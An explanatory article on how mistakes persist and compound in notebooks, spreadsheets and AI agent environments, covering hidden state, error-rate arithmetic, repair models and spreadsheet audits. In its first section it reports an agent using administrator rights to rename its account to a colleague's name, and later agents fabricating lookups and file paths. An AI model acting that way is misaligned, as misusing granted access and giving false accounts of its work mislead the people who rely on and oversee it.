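# How AI agents' mistakes persist, spread and are repaired in spreadsheets, notebooks and other environments that keep state

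## What persistent state is and how a mistake survives in it

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as running code, editing files and querying databases, and reading the results. The model itself only produces text. A second piece of software, the *harness*, turns that text into actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which they work. The harness gives the model a *context*, its current input text, which contains the instructions, the earlier actions and their results. The model answers with a request to use a *tool*, such as a command line, a spreadsheet program or a remote calendar service. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

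*Persistent state* is whatever an action leaves behind that later actions read, such as variables in memory, spreadsheet cells, files and database records. A chatbot that gets a sum wrong gives one wrong answer, but an agent may write the wrong sum into a budget that another step reads an hour later. The result can then be wrong even if every later step is correct in itself.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat and used them to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and waited, reporting for 81 turns that no reply had come. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming the account and messaging the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. When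 the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not copied the repository and its account was still named "Alex Turner".

### How a notebook keeps state

A computational notebook is a document that mixes text with short blocks of code, called *cells*. A person or an agent runs the cells one at a time, and each cell's output appears beneath it. The notebook uses a *kernel*, which Project Jupyter's *What is Jupyter?* describes as a long-running program that holds the data and objects the code creates. Variables survive from one cell to the next and disappear when the kernel shuts down. *FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) explains that cells exchange data by reading from and writing to one shared store rather than directly, and that a user may run any cell at any time.

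Three cells are enough to show the trouble this can cause.

```
price = 100            (cell 1)
price = price * 1.1    (cell 2)
total = price * 10     (cell 3)
```

The first sets a price, the second raises it by 10%, and the third multiplies it by a quantity of 10. What the notebook displays depends on what somebody ran, and in which order:

| Cells run, in order | Price in the kernel | Total on screen | Total from a clean run of the current code |
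|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 110 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3 | 121 | 1,210 | 1,100 |
| 1, 2, 3, 2 | 121 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 1, 2, 3, then an edit of cell 1 to 120 that nobody runs | 110 | 1,100 | 1,320 |

In the second row, the total is 10% too high, and nothing in the saved code shows why. This is *hidden state*, which affects results but can't be determined from the visible document. Running cell 2 twice can produce it, and so can deleting a cell, because the cell's effects stay in memory after its code is gone (*Plainbook*, 2026). The last row shows a *stale output*, a displayed result that the current code and data would no longer produce.

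A saved notebook keeps a partial record of the order in which its cells ran, although *Using Jupyter for reproducible scientific workflows* (Beg, Taka and colleagues, 2021) says that it does not store the order of execution. Project Jupyter's description of the file format gives every code cell an execution count, so the notebook in the second row would carry the numbers 1, 3 and 4. From the missing 2, a careful reader can tell that something ran in between, which could have been cell 2, an earlier version of cell 3, or a cell that no longer exists.

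Real analyses go wrong in the same way. Freund and colleagues describe a scientist who multiplies air-pollution readings by a calibration factor of 1.8, overwriting the originals, then changes the factor to 1.85 and reruns the cell. The readings have now been multiplied by both factors, or 3.33 in total, and the plot shows air well into the unhealthy range. Rerunning the plot doesn't help, because it uses the stored values. The fix is to write the calibrated readings to a new column. In the price example, a cell 2 that read `new_price = price * 1.1` would give 110 however many times it ran.

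Freund and colleagues call a notebook *output consistent* when its displayed outputs match those of a top-to-bottom run of the current code from an empty store. *When Do Reactive Notebooks Fail to React?* (2025) sets a stricter test, which also requires memory and the outside environment, including files and remote services, to match a run from scratch. The third row of the table passes the first test but fails the second, because the kernel holds 121. The stricter test seems more relevant for an agent, because its next line of code will read memory, not the displayed outputs.

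Beg and colleagues recommend the usual remedy of restarting the kernel and running every cell from the top. This works as long as the mistake is only in memory. Suppose instead that cell 1 read the price from a file and cell 2 wrote the raised price back. After two runs of cell 2, the file would hold 121. Restarting the kernel would not change the file, and the full rerun would raise the price a third time.

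### How a spreadsheet keeps state

A spreadsheet normally protects its users from most of this. Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation* explains that Excel builds a tree of which cells depend on which others. When someone changes a cell, Excel marks all its direct and indirect dependents as "dirty" and recalculates them in order. In automatic mode, it recalculates after every entry. If a formula refers to itself, the spreadsheet equivalent of cell 2, Excel warns of a circular reference.

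Stale outputs occur in manual calculation mode, which people use for workbooks too large to recalculate after every edit. Current versions of Excel strike through stale values, though Microsoft's *Stale Value Formatting* lists exceptions, including values from external data sources.

Recalculation can only follow formulas, however. Suppose cell A1 holds a price of 100, B1 holds the formula `=A1*1.1` and C1 holds `=B1*10`, so C1 shows 1,100. If somebody pastes the number 110 over the formula in B1, C1 is still correct. But when the price in A1 rises to 120 a month later, C1 still shows 1,100 instead of 1,320. Excel doesn't mark B1 or C1 as dirty or strike through their values, because B1 no longer depends on A1.

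*Detecting Errors in Spreadsheets* (2008) describes this overwriting, also called *hardwiring*, as a typical spreadsheet error, made to remove a rounding difference or an unexpected result. According to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), it usually happens because the user does not realise that the cell contains a formula, and the sheet is then likely to be right for that user but wrong for the next one. A 1995 survey of one Australian mining company found hardwiring in about 30% of its spreadsheets.

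### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday English uses more or less interchangeably, and researchers who study agents have begun to use the engineers' terms. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or presumed cause of an error.

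In the notebook, the extra run of cell 2 is the fault and the 121 in memory is the error. The failure comes when a customer gets a bill for 1,210. Spreadsheet researchers use "error" more loosely, for both the act of overwriting a formula and the wrong number that results.

A *latent error* is a wrong value or belief that is in the state and that nothing has yet exposed. In the third row of the table, the screen is right but the price in memory is wrong, so the next cell that uses the price will use the wrong value. Computation then turns one error into others, as when 121 becomes 1,210 and that figure goes into a report. But a latent error may do no harm. Somebody may rerun cell 1, which sets the price back to 100 before anything reads the 121. Avižienis and colleagues list overwriting as one way an error can disappear, and note that the system may also never need the part of the state that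 is wrong.

The pasted 110 is a slightly different case because every number in the workbook is still correct on the day of the paste. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of flaw a dormant fault, and it causes no error until the price change activates it. Someone checking the sheet on the first day could have caught the problem only by looking at the formulas as well as the values.

### What the environment holds and what the agent has read

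*Environment state* consists of the local files and running processes that Guo and colleagues describe, plus data held by remote services, such as database rows. The context contains a description of that state. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) calls the state the "world" and the description the "record", and observes that nothing forces the record to be correct.

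An agent can be wrong about what the environment holds. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a shop's configuration file, where free shipping starts at an order total of 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that the order does not qualify for free shipping. The paper defines an observation *o*, which the agent got by reading a resource *R*, as stale at a later step *j* if *o* is still in the context and *o* ≠ read<sub>*j*</sub>(*R*), the result of reading *R* again at step *j*.

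They also measured the effect by letting agents read an altered sentence in a document and then immediately restoring the original. Three recent models reached the answer that fitted the restored text in 15, 20 and 24 of 40 tasks. When nobody tampered with the documents, each of them got all 40. Because the test forces the mismatch every time, it shows how much damage a stale observation does but not how often one occurs. The same problem arises in databases. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that keeps writing queries for an old table layout after the columns have been renamed. Some of those queries fail visibly, and others return wrong results without an error message. Even a repair can cause a mismatch, since restoring an earlier copy of the environment leaves the agent's context full of actions whose effects no longer exist.

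An agent can also be right about which value is stored when the value itself is wrong. Pakhomov and colleagues ran agents on a benchmark in which they fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, and get a receipt for every value they set. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that the agents called finished, more than a third, the grid held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as set. The receipts were accurate, since the agent had written the value. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, all 72 writes that reported success had changed the database as they should. A receipt is therefore decent evidence that a write happened, but no evidence that the value written was correct.

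The two situations call for different checks. Rereading the file would have corrected the shipping threshold, but rereading the grid would have returned the value the agent expected. Only comparing that value with its source could have exposed the mistake. Wang and colleagues make a related point about conventional integrity checks, which can show that nobody has corrupted a stored item but not that the item was true in the first place, which depends on its origin and meaning.

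### Why human errors are a useful comparison, and where it may break

Researchers have been counting people's mistakes of this kind for decades. *Spreadsheet Errors* draws on surveys of spreadsheet practice that go back to 1987, whereas most studies of agents in such environments date from 2025 and 2026. The failures are silent whether a person or an agent causes them. Freund and colleagues say that an inconsistent output in a notebook looks valid.

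Agents also work in notebook-like environments. *CaveAgent* (2026) presents an agent that works inside a persistent Python kernel and treats each turn as a notebook cell. *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in a similar environment, which runs a cell statement by statement and keeps the effects of earlier statements if a later one crashes. This saves work, but it also means an agent could reach 1,210 through ordinary debugging. If its cell raises the price and then crashes on the next line, the agent might fix that line and rerun the whole cell, which would raise the price a second time.

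Mao and colleagues nonetheless think hidden state is less of a problem for agents than for people. They argue that an agent's history records every cell, output and error in the order of execution, so the agent can see, for example, that cell 2 ran twice. They don't test this argument separately. It seems sound for a short run with one agent and nobody else editing. It is weaker when the harness shortens a long history, or when a second agent or a person takes over the notebook without the log. In designs like *CaveAgent*, the context holds only a brief description of each variable while the data stay in the kernel, so a wrong number may never appear in the text that the model reads.

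An agent's work also differs from a colleague's in volume and speed. Half the tasks in Mao and colleagues' main test set take 51 or more calls to outside services, and a tenth take about 200 or more. The agent that renamed its account acted roughly once every 13 seconds. A person reviewing such work afterwards faces far more intermediate steps than a colleague's spreadsheet usually involves. Guo and colleagues also warn that an agent may break a live system before its user notices anything.

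Agents may also make mistakes for different reasons than people do. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs, and in 25 of them the trouble began with a fabrication, such as claiming a lookup that never took place or presenting a placeholder as a real file path. Rates of human typing and formula errors are a poor guide to how often agents fabricate. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) found that models were moderately successful at editing single cells but weak at keeping linked cells consistent across longer tasks, so an error rate per cell may understate how much goes wrong in a whole workbook.

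People and agents may make the same spreadsheet mistake for different reasons. In the tests for *MBABench* (2026), agents built for Excel tended to enter fixed numbers where a finance professional would want formulas. The numbers were typically correct, which suggests that the agents calculated them elsewhere and copied them in. A person who enters a fixed number has usually failed to notice that the cell held a formula, and *Spreadsheet Errors* recommends locking formula cells to prevent this. Locking would not help with an agent that builds the sheet itself and never writes the formula.

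## Theory: how small error rates compound and what an agent must remember

A spreadsheet total or an agent's report usually rests on a long series of earlier results, and a mistake in any of them can make it wrong. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. Each step is then right with probability 1 − *e*, all *n* steps are right with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the chance of at least one mistake is

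*E* = 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

*Complexity Metrics for Spreadsheet Models* (Bregar, 2008) gives this formula for a *cascade* of cells, in which each cell uses the results of earlier ones. For a spreadsheet, *e* is the *cell error rate*, the share of cells in which an error originates. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) counts a mistake once, in the cell where somebody made it, even if copied cells repeat it and dependent cells inherit it.

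In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) applies this reasoning to 25 and 100 cells. If 1% of cells contain an error, the chance of a wrong result is 22% for 25 cells and 63% for 100. At 3.9%, the average in laboratory studies of people building spreadsheets, the chances are 63% and 98%. The risk for 100 cells is the same whether they form one long chain or 25 cascades of four cells, as long as the final figure depends on all of them.

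People tend to greatly underestimate the chance that a spreadsheet contains an error. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), many people who hear that 5% of formulas are wrong put that chance at 15% or 20%. At that error rate, a spreadsheet with only ten formulas has about a 40% chance of containing an error.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps a task can have before the chance of a flawless run drops to *s*. With accuracy *p* = 1 − *e* per step, the answer is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of a flawless run at 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance at 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long. The calculation assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever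 happened before, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues offer it only as an illustration, and both assumptions matter a good deal.

### Copied, uneven and masked errors

Spreadsheet cells often contain copies of the same formula. If somebody writes a formula and copies it down ten rows, a mistake in it appears ten times, but there was only one chance to make it. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites an audit in which each separate mistake involved about ten cells on average. If 100 cells consist of ten such blocks, *n* should be closer to 10 than to 100. With a 1% error rate, changing *n* from 100 to 10 reduces the estimated risk of at least one mistake from 63% to about 10%.

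*Correctness is not enough* (2008) calculates the risk of error from the number of unique formulas instead of the number of formula cells. The workbooks it describes have between 3,000 and 150,000 formula cells but only 35 to 350 unique formulas. With a 1% error rate per unique formula, the chance of at least one error is still 30% for 35 formulas and 97% for 350. Panko adds that copying introduces its own errors, especially when the formula changes in complicated ways as it is copied, so the true number of chances for error, *n*, lies between the two counts.

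Cells also differ in how easy they are to get wrong. Bregar compares two ways of building the same calculation, one with five cells that include a complicated formula, the other with nine simple cells. If the error rate *e* is 1% for every cell, the chance of at least one error is 5% for the five-cell version and 9% for the nine-cell version. But if the complicated formula goes wrong 10% of the time, the five-cell version's risk rises to 14%. In general, when each cell has its own error rate, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *e*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *e*<sub>*n*</sub>). Bregar proposes measures of complexity for setting these rates but does not validate them in practice.

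Some errors never reach the result. *Spreadsheet Errors* assumes that almost any error makes the final figure wrong. This is reasonable for a long sum but less so for other calculations. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in which each answer was the largest of several numbers. Losing one number did not change the answer when another was larger. If half of all errors are *masked* in this way, an error rate of 1% acts like 0.5%, and the risk of a wrong result from 100 cells falls from 63% to 39%. A masked error may start to affect the result when the other numbers change, as with the pasted price of 110.

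### How much checking helps

An *inspection* is a systematic search, cell by cell or line by line, meant to find every error. Panko puts the average detection rate in spreadsheet experiments at 60%. If the inspector corrects every error found and introduces no new ones, an error rate of 1% falls to 0.4%. A second inspection that independently found 60% of the remaining errors would reduce the rate to 0.16%.

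| Errors per cell | Risk with 25 cells | Risk with 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.4% (1% after one inspection) | 10% | 33% |
| 0.16% (after a second, independent inspection) | 4% | 15% |

After one inspection, the 100-cell case still has a one-in-three chance of a wrong result. The 15% in the last row is too low, because the errors that survive an inspection are mostly the hard ones. Suppose half of all errors are easy, with a 90% chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The first inspector finds 60% of all errors. Of every 100 errors, 40 remain, and 35 of those are hard. A second inspector with the same skill finds only 15 of the 40, or 38%. The error rate falls to 0.25% instead of 0.16%, and the chance of a wrong result in the 100-cell case is 22% instead of 15%.

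This happens even if the two inspectors never speak to each other. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) addresses the general problem for software, where the value of combining methods depends on how good each one is and how often they miss the same faults. Panko's data fit this pattern. In one experiment, individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet. Three independent searches at that rate would find 95%, but teams of three found 83%. The gains were largest for the errors that were hardest to find, so a second inspector still helps.

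AI checkers overlap too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models label the same pieces of text and measured how strongly their mistakes coincided. If *k* judges have an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. It may seem natural to use a more varied panel, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not remove the shared errors. Its ten judges were worth 3.5. Both papers tested judgements about text, so the figures may not carry over to workbooks or code.

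A checker can also rely on the same information as the worker, a problem that Wang and colleagues consider central to verifying agents' work. If the first agent copied a figure wrongly into its notes, a second agent that compares the budget with those notes will approve the figure. Checking the original source would help more than having another agent read the notes, as with the wrong grid values that receipts confirmed.

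### Repair during a run

The formula so far counts every mistake, but an agent that notices one after five steps and fixes it may still finish with a correct result. A simple Markov chain with two states, clean and corrupted, illustrates the effect of repair. Its rates are made up, not fitted to any agent's behaviour.

At each step, a clean state becomes corrupted with probability *c*, and a corrupted state becomes fully clean again with probability *r*. If *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the chance that the state is clean after step *t*, then

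*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (1 − *c*)*x*<sub>*t*</sub> + *r*(1 − *x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

If *c* is 2% and nothing is repaired, the chance of a clean state after 100 steps is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 13%. If *r* is 10%, the chance of a clean state, *x*, settles where corruption and repair balance, at *cx* = *r*(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = *r*/(*r* + *c*) = 83%. It gets close to that level within about 20 steps and stays there however long the run lasts.

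Even repair that works only one time in ten makes a large difference. But the chance of getting through 100 steps without any corruption is still 13%, and in the long run the agent spends one step in six working on a corrupted state. What it sends or saves during those steps may be wrong.

A repair rate of 10% per step may be too high for a small model. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, later recovered from 19% of its erroneous steps and corrected every error in 14% of the runs that contained any. These are rates over the rest of a run, not per step. If the model typically had 20 steps left to notice an error, 19% would correspond to a repair rate of only about 1% per step, and the two-state chain would be clean about a third of the time. A stronger model may well do better.

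Fitting such a chain properly takes more than choosing two rates. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) sort the recorded steps of many runs into states and count the moves between them. They test whether the next state depends only on the current one, then check the fitted chain against held-out runs. The method worked on seven controlled sets of records, and they leave raw records from two widely used agent benchmarks for later work. Its states, such as planning or reading a tool's result, are visible in a log. A "corrupted" state is harder to identify because a log doesn't mark latent errors.

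Correcting a value also may not fully repair the mistake. Suppose an agent finds the 121 in the notebook and resets the price to 110. The total of 1,210 stays on screen until somebody reruns cell 3, and a bill that has already gone out stays wrong. Wang and colleagues likewise note that restoring a backup can't unsend a message. They also warn that a missing reply doesn't prove a request failed. The service may have carried out the request and only the reply was lost, in which case a retry repeats the action.

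They allow for this with a third state, irreversible failure, again using illustrative numbers. Each step has a 3% chance of corrupting a clean state and a 5% chance of turning a corrupted one into a permanent failure. After 100 steps, about 10% of runs have avoided permanent failure without repair, compared with about 60% when each step has a 25% chance of repairing a corrupted state. Unlike in the two-state chain, the share of surviving runs never levels off, and even with repair it falls to about 10% by step 500. Repair delays permanent failure in this model, and preventing the irreversible step matters more as runs get longer.

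### Whether the error rate changes along the way

The *hazard* is the chance of failing at the next moment, given that nothing has failed yet. If it is constant, the success rate decays exponentially as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests this as a baseline. Each agent then has a half-life, measured in the time a human would need for the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found a roughly geometric decline with task length in 10,664 runs, much as a constant hazard predicts. How steeply success fell depended almost as much on the task as on the model. Among the three main types of task, it fell fastest where one misapplied edit spoiled everything after it.

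However, a curve of success against task length can make agents seem to become more reliable as they work, even when they don't. If half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 10%, and neither rate changes, the average risk among runs that haven't yet failed starts at 5.5% per step. After 50 steps it has dropped to about 1.1%, because nearly all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks.

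Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this. The usual curves are compatible with a hazard that rises within each task, so they can't support Ord's revised view from 2026 that it falls. Zhao instead proposes running the same tasks more than once. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at one-hour tasks should be as likely as succeeding once at two-hour tasks of similar difficulty, since the total exposure is the same. If the hazard rises during a task, succeeding once at the two-hour tasks should be less likely.

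Zhao applied the test to public data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results were evidence against a hazard that is constant or falling on average. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. If long tasks are harder from the start, the same results could appear without any deterioration during the run.

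More direct evidence comes from what agents do right after a mistake. Wang and colleagues cite repeated runs of the same model on the same tasks, in which an unusual tool call made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in models' histories and found that later accuracy fell, though models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. The independence assumption looks doubtful for at least some agents. In the two-state chain, further errors would make a full repair harder because there would be more to fix. If the repair rate *r* dropped from 10% to 4%, the state would be clean 67% of the time instead of 83%.

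### What the remaining work requires

An agent can also make mistakes when its harness shortens a long history and removes information the agent still needs. Not everything in the history matters. Mehrotra and colleagues define the *Execution Information Requirement* (EIR) as the minimum amount of information from earlier steps that must remain accessible for the agent to complete the rest correctly.

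The paper's example is an agent fixing a time-zone bug. The agent only has to say which file to edit and whether the corrected function should return a time with a time zone attached ("aware") or without one ("naive"). It could have reached this point through any of six histories. Two of them lead to the same answer, "dates.py, aware", so the agent can forget which of the two happened. A third leads to "dates.py, naive", so the agent must be able to tell it apart from the first two. The six histories lead to four different answers in total, and telling four answers apart takes log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits. The EIR is therefore 2 bits, however many pages of logs the agent has read.

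In general, two histories belong to the same group if every possible future input calls for the same output after either of them. With *N* such groups,

EIR = log<sub>2</sub> *N*

The agent must store enough information to tell the groups apart. If two groups left it with the same stored information, it would respond identically in both cases, and at least one response would be wrong. It doesn't need to store anything else, because the group determines every later answer.

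How much an agent must remember depends heavily on what it has to do next. Suppose it has read 16 numbers, each between 0 and 9,999. If the remaining work needs only the largest, the EIR is log<sub>2</sub> 10,000, or about 13 bits. If a later step may need any of the 16, the EIR is 16 times as large, about 213 bits. A summary that records only the maximum would be enough for the first task but would omit nearly everything the second might need.

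The *information pressure* is the EIR divided by the capacity of the accessible storage, both in bits. An agent that may need any of 16 numbers but has room for four is under a pressure of 4. When the pressure is above 1, no agent can guarantee success, though it may succeed by luck in a particular case. At 1 or below, success is possible, but the agent must still keep the right information and use it correctly.

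Files and notebook variables count as storage if the agent can read them. Suppose the harness has cut the log for the notebook in which cell 2 raises the price by 10%. To make sure the price has gone up exactly once, the agent needs to know whether cell 2 has already run. It can't tell from the code, which is the same either way, but if cell 1 shows a starting price of 100, it can find out by reading the current price from the kernel.

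The EIR is a worst-case bound, and calculating it requires a precise list of the possible histories, future inputs and required outputs, which real tasks seldom provide. Mehrotra and colleagues instead estimated peak memory demand in 3,592 runs of a software agent, and found no significant link with failure after controlling for run length and task difficulty. The EIR also doesn't account for whether a stored value is correct, since a price of 121 takes up as much room as a price of 110.

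### Rebuilding a lost value

If an agent has lost a value but can still look it up, restoring it takes one read. Otherwise the agent has to recompute it from earlier results, some of which may also be missing and need rebuilding first. Mehrotra and colleagues call this set of earlier results and computations the *recovery cone*. It extends back from the lost value until it reaches things the agent still has.

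In calculations for 64-step tasks, rebuilding a lost result from the second half of the task took 13 computations on average when each step used one earlier result, 38.5 when each step used two, and 45.3 when each step used four. These figures assume that the agent saves each rebuilt result and reuses it. Without reuse, the averages for two and four earlier results rose to about 44,000 and 11 billion.

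The number of computations grows so quickly because many results depend on the same earlier ones. Suppose every result is the sum of the two before it. Rebuilding the 30th takes 30 computations if the agent works from the start and keeps each result, but more than 1.6 million if it works backwards and recomputes every input each time it comes up.

The size of a cone determines the total work. Its depth, the length of the longest chain of results that depend on one another, limits how much of it can happen in parallel. Two cones in the study each contained 56 results, but one was 25 steps deep and the other 40.

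Rebuilding can also introduce new errors. If each recomputation independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is 12% over 13 recomputations and 36% over 45. Saving an important intermediate result in a file therefore protects against new mistakes as well as saving time, provided the saved value is right. If it is wrong, everything that has used it must be corrected too. Excel updates dependent formulas automatically, but in a notebook or a folder of exported reports, whoever corrects the value normally has to find and update the affected results.

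To recompute a recovery cone, the agent also needs its starting inputs. If cell 2 has overwritten the only file that held the original price with the raised price, the agent can't recompute from the original. It can still recover the original price by dividing by 1.1 once for each time the cell ran, but only if it knows how many times that was.

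## Field evidence: audits of working spreadsheets and public failures

The compounding formula requires an error rate, and since the 1980s auditors have tried to measure one in spreadsheets that organisations already use. Researchers call this a *field audit*. Nobody knows beforehand how many errors the spreadsheet contains, so the auditor has to decide what counts as an error and can report only the errors found.

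### How common errors are

Panko combined six sets of audits covering 85 spreadsheets. Commercial firms did most of the auditing, which took several days per spreadsheet. The auditors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets.

Older audits found errors in far fewer spreadsheets. *Spreadsheet Errors* lists 367 spreadsheets audited up to 2000, of which only 24% had errors, and attributes the low rate to older methods that probably missed most errors. The rates also depended on what counted as an error. A study of British tax returns from 1992 supplied 273 of the 367 spreadsheets, and it reported only errors large enough to require additional tax. The earliest audit, from 1987, is listed with an error rate of 21% because 4 of its 19 spreadsheets had serious errors. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports that only 5 of the 19 were free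 of both errors and poor practices, so counting every error and poor practice would have raised the rate to 74%.

The share of *cells* with errors is much less certain. Panko's table of 85 spreadsheets gives a cell error rate for only three of them: 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5%. In an earlier compilation, from 2005, Panko put the average at 5.2% for 43 spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues traced that figure to its sources and found that 30 of the 43 came from one study of project finance models. The auditors in that study had raised "issues" about 6.9% of the unique formulas in the first version of each model. The study did not define an issue, and the developers went on to revise their models six times on average, so the 6.9% isn't an error rate for finished spreadsheets. The average for the other 13 spreadsheets is about 1.3%.

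Panko's later table still includes those 30 models but omits the 6.9% figure. It counts all of them as containing errors, which seems questionable because they were first drafts. Leaving them out only lowers the share of spreadsheets with errors from 94% to 91%, though. The two largest remaining audits also used narrow criteria, since one counted only "major" errors and the other only spreadsheets that were off by at least 5%. The claim that most audited spreadsheets contain errors is therefore better supported than any average error rate per cell. It may not hold for spreadsheets in general, because a company that pays for days of checking is presumably working on a large deal, distrusts the workbook or has some other reason to check it.

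Averages also hide large differences between workbooks. *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (2008) reports 1,832 errors in three workbooks from one company, or 3.03% of the non-empty cells. The workbooks' individual rates were 0.08%, 1.3% and 6.7%. Only 241 of the errors, in 0.4% of the cells, were *quantitative*, meaning they made a number wrong. The rest were *qualitative* errors, which are practices that may produce wrong numbers later.

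### An audit of 50 spreadsheets

*An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes a fixed auditing procedure and its application to 50 spreadsheets from a wide range of sources. The auditors were students or recent graduates in business and engineering, with about ten hours of training. They ran two checking programs, studied maps that showed where formulas broke a pattern, and then read every formula they had not yet reviewed. Each audit took an average of 3.25 hours.

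The audit found errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets. There were 483 separate errors, counting a copied mistake only once, and they affected 4,855 cells, or about ten cells each. Among the 47 spreadsheets, the median was seven separate errors and the maximum was 65. In one spreadsheet, errors affected 1,711 cells.

The same audit yields very different error rates, depending on what one counts:

| Errors counted | Divided by | Rate |
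|---|---|---|
| All affected cells | All 270,722 formulas | 1.79% |
| Affected cells with a wrong result | All 270,722 formulas | 0.87% |
| Separate errors | All 270,722 formulas | 0.18% |
| Median number of separate errors (7) | Median number of unique formulas (105 or 193) | Roughly 4% to 7% |

The 0.87% comes from *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics*, which explains that the higher figure includes formulas with a typed-in number that still gave the right result. The last row has two values for unique formulas because the two checking programs recognised copies differently. Its error rate is only a rough estimate, because it divides one median by another, and it also includes harmless typed-in numbers. But it is the closest of the four to the rate the compounding formula needs, because it counts a formula and its copies once, whereas the 1.79% counts every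 copy.

Of the 483 errors, 182 were numbers typed into formulas, 159 were references to the wrong cells and 106 were faulty logic. Copying and pasting accounted for 17 and omissions for 13. Only six were wrong input data, but this is probably an undercount, because most spreadsheets don't document where their data come from and an auditor has no practical way to check them. By contrast, when Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann interviewed 45 executives and senior managers or analysts for *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, the interviewees mentioned inaccurate data more often than any other problem. Errors inherited from reused spreadsheets came second.

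The audit probably missed other errors. The auditors couldn't ask the developers what a formula was for, and they sometimes accepted one as correct when they were unsure. They also worked much faster than professionals do. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) puts a commercial inspection at about 50 hours per person for a team of three to five.

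### Which errors change the result

Auditors can also mistake an unusual formula for a wrong one. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007) describes an audit in which five organisations each provided five spreadsheets and access to their developers. Two researchers audited every spreadsheet independently and pooled their findings. They then discussed each suspicious formula with its developer, corrected the confirmed errors one at a time, and recorded how much each correction changed the most important affected cell.

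The researchers raised 381 issues, but only 117 turned out to be errors. The rest were poor practices or not problems at all. This is a good reason to distrust the old 5.2% average, which was based mainly on issues that auditors raised.

Of the 25 spreadsheets, 16 had at least one confirmed error and 11 had an error that changed a result. Of the 117 errors, 47 had no effect on any number, often because the formula pointed to a wrong cell that held the same value as the right one. These errors are dormant faults, like the pasted price of 110.

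Twelve of the other 70 errors affected percentages, which changed by 22% on average. Of the remaining 58 errors, 24 changed a result by less than $10,000, while the largest changed one by more than $110 million. In relative terms, most changes were below 10%, but four exceeded 100%.

The number of errors in a workbook was a poor guide to the damage they did. One workbook had 44 confirmed errors, and the largest changed a result by about $217,000. The workbook with the $110 million error had only seven. A spreadsheet's importance was no guide to its quality either. One of the best in the sample scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where a mistake would have done little harm. A large financial firm's spreadsheets for calculating billions of dollars in tax liabilities were hard to understand and prone to errors.

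Most developers did no testing as such. When the researchers pointed out a wrong formula, the developers usually saw the error at once and rarely needed an explanation, so lack of knowledge can't account for most of these errors. Some had already known that a formula wasn't quite right but kept it because it gave the right answer, which lets a dormant fault survive.

One small consulting company provided five spreadsheets in which the auditors found no errors. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) considers this anomalous and argues that nobody produces a large error-free spreadsheet by chance, so the company must have used repeated cell-by-cell testing or some other effective process. The auditors may also have missed errors, which the audit result alone cannot rule out.

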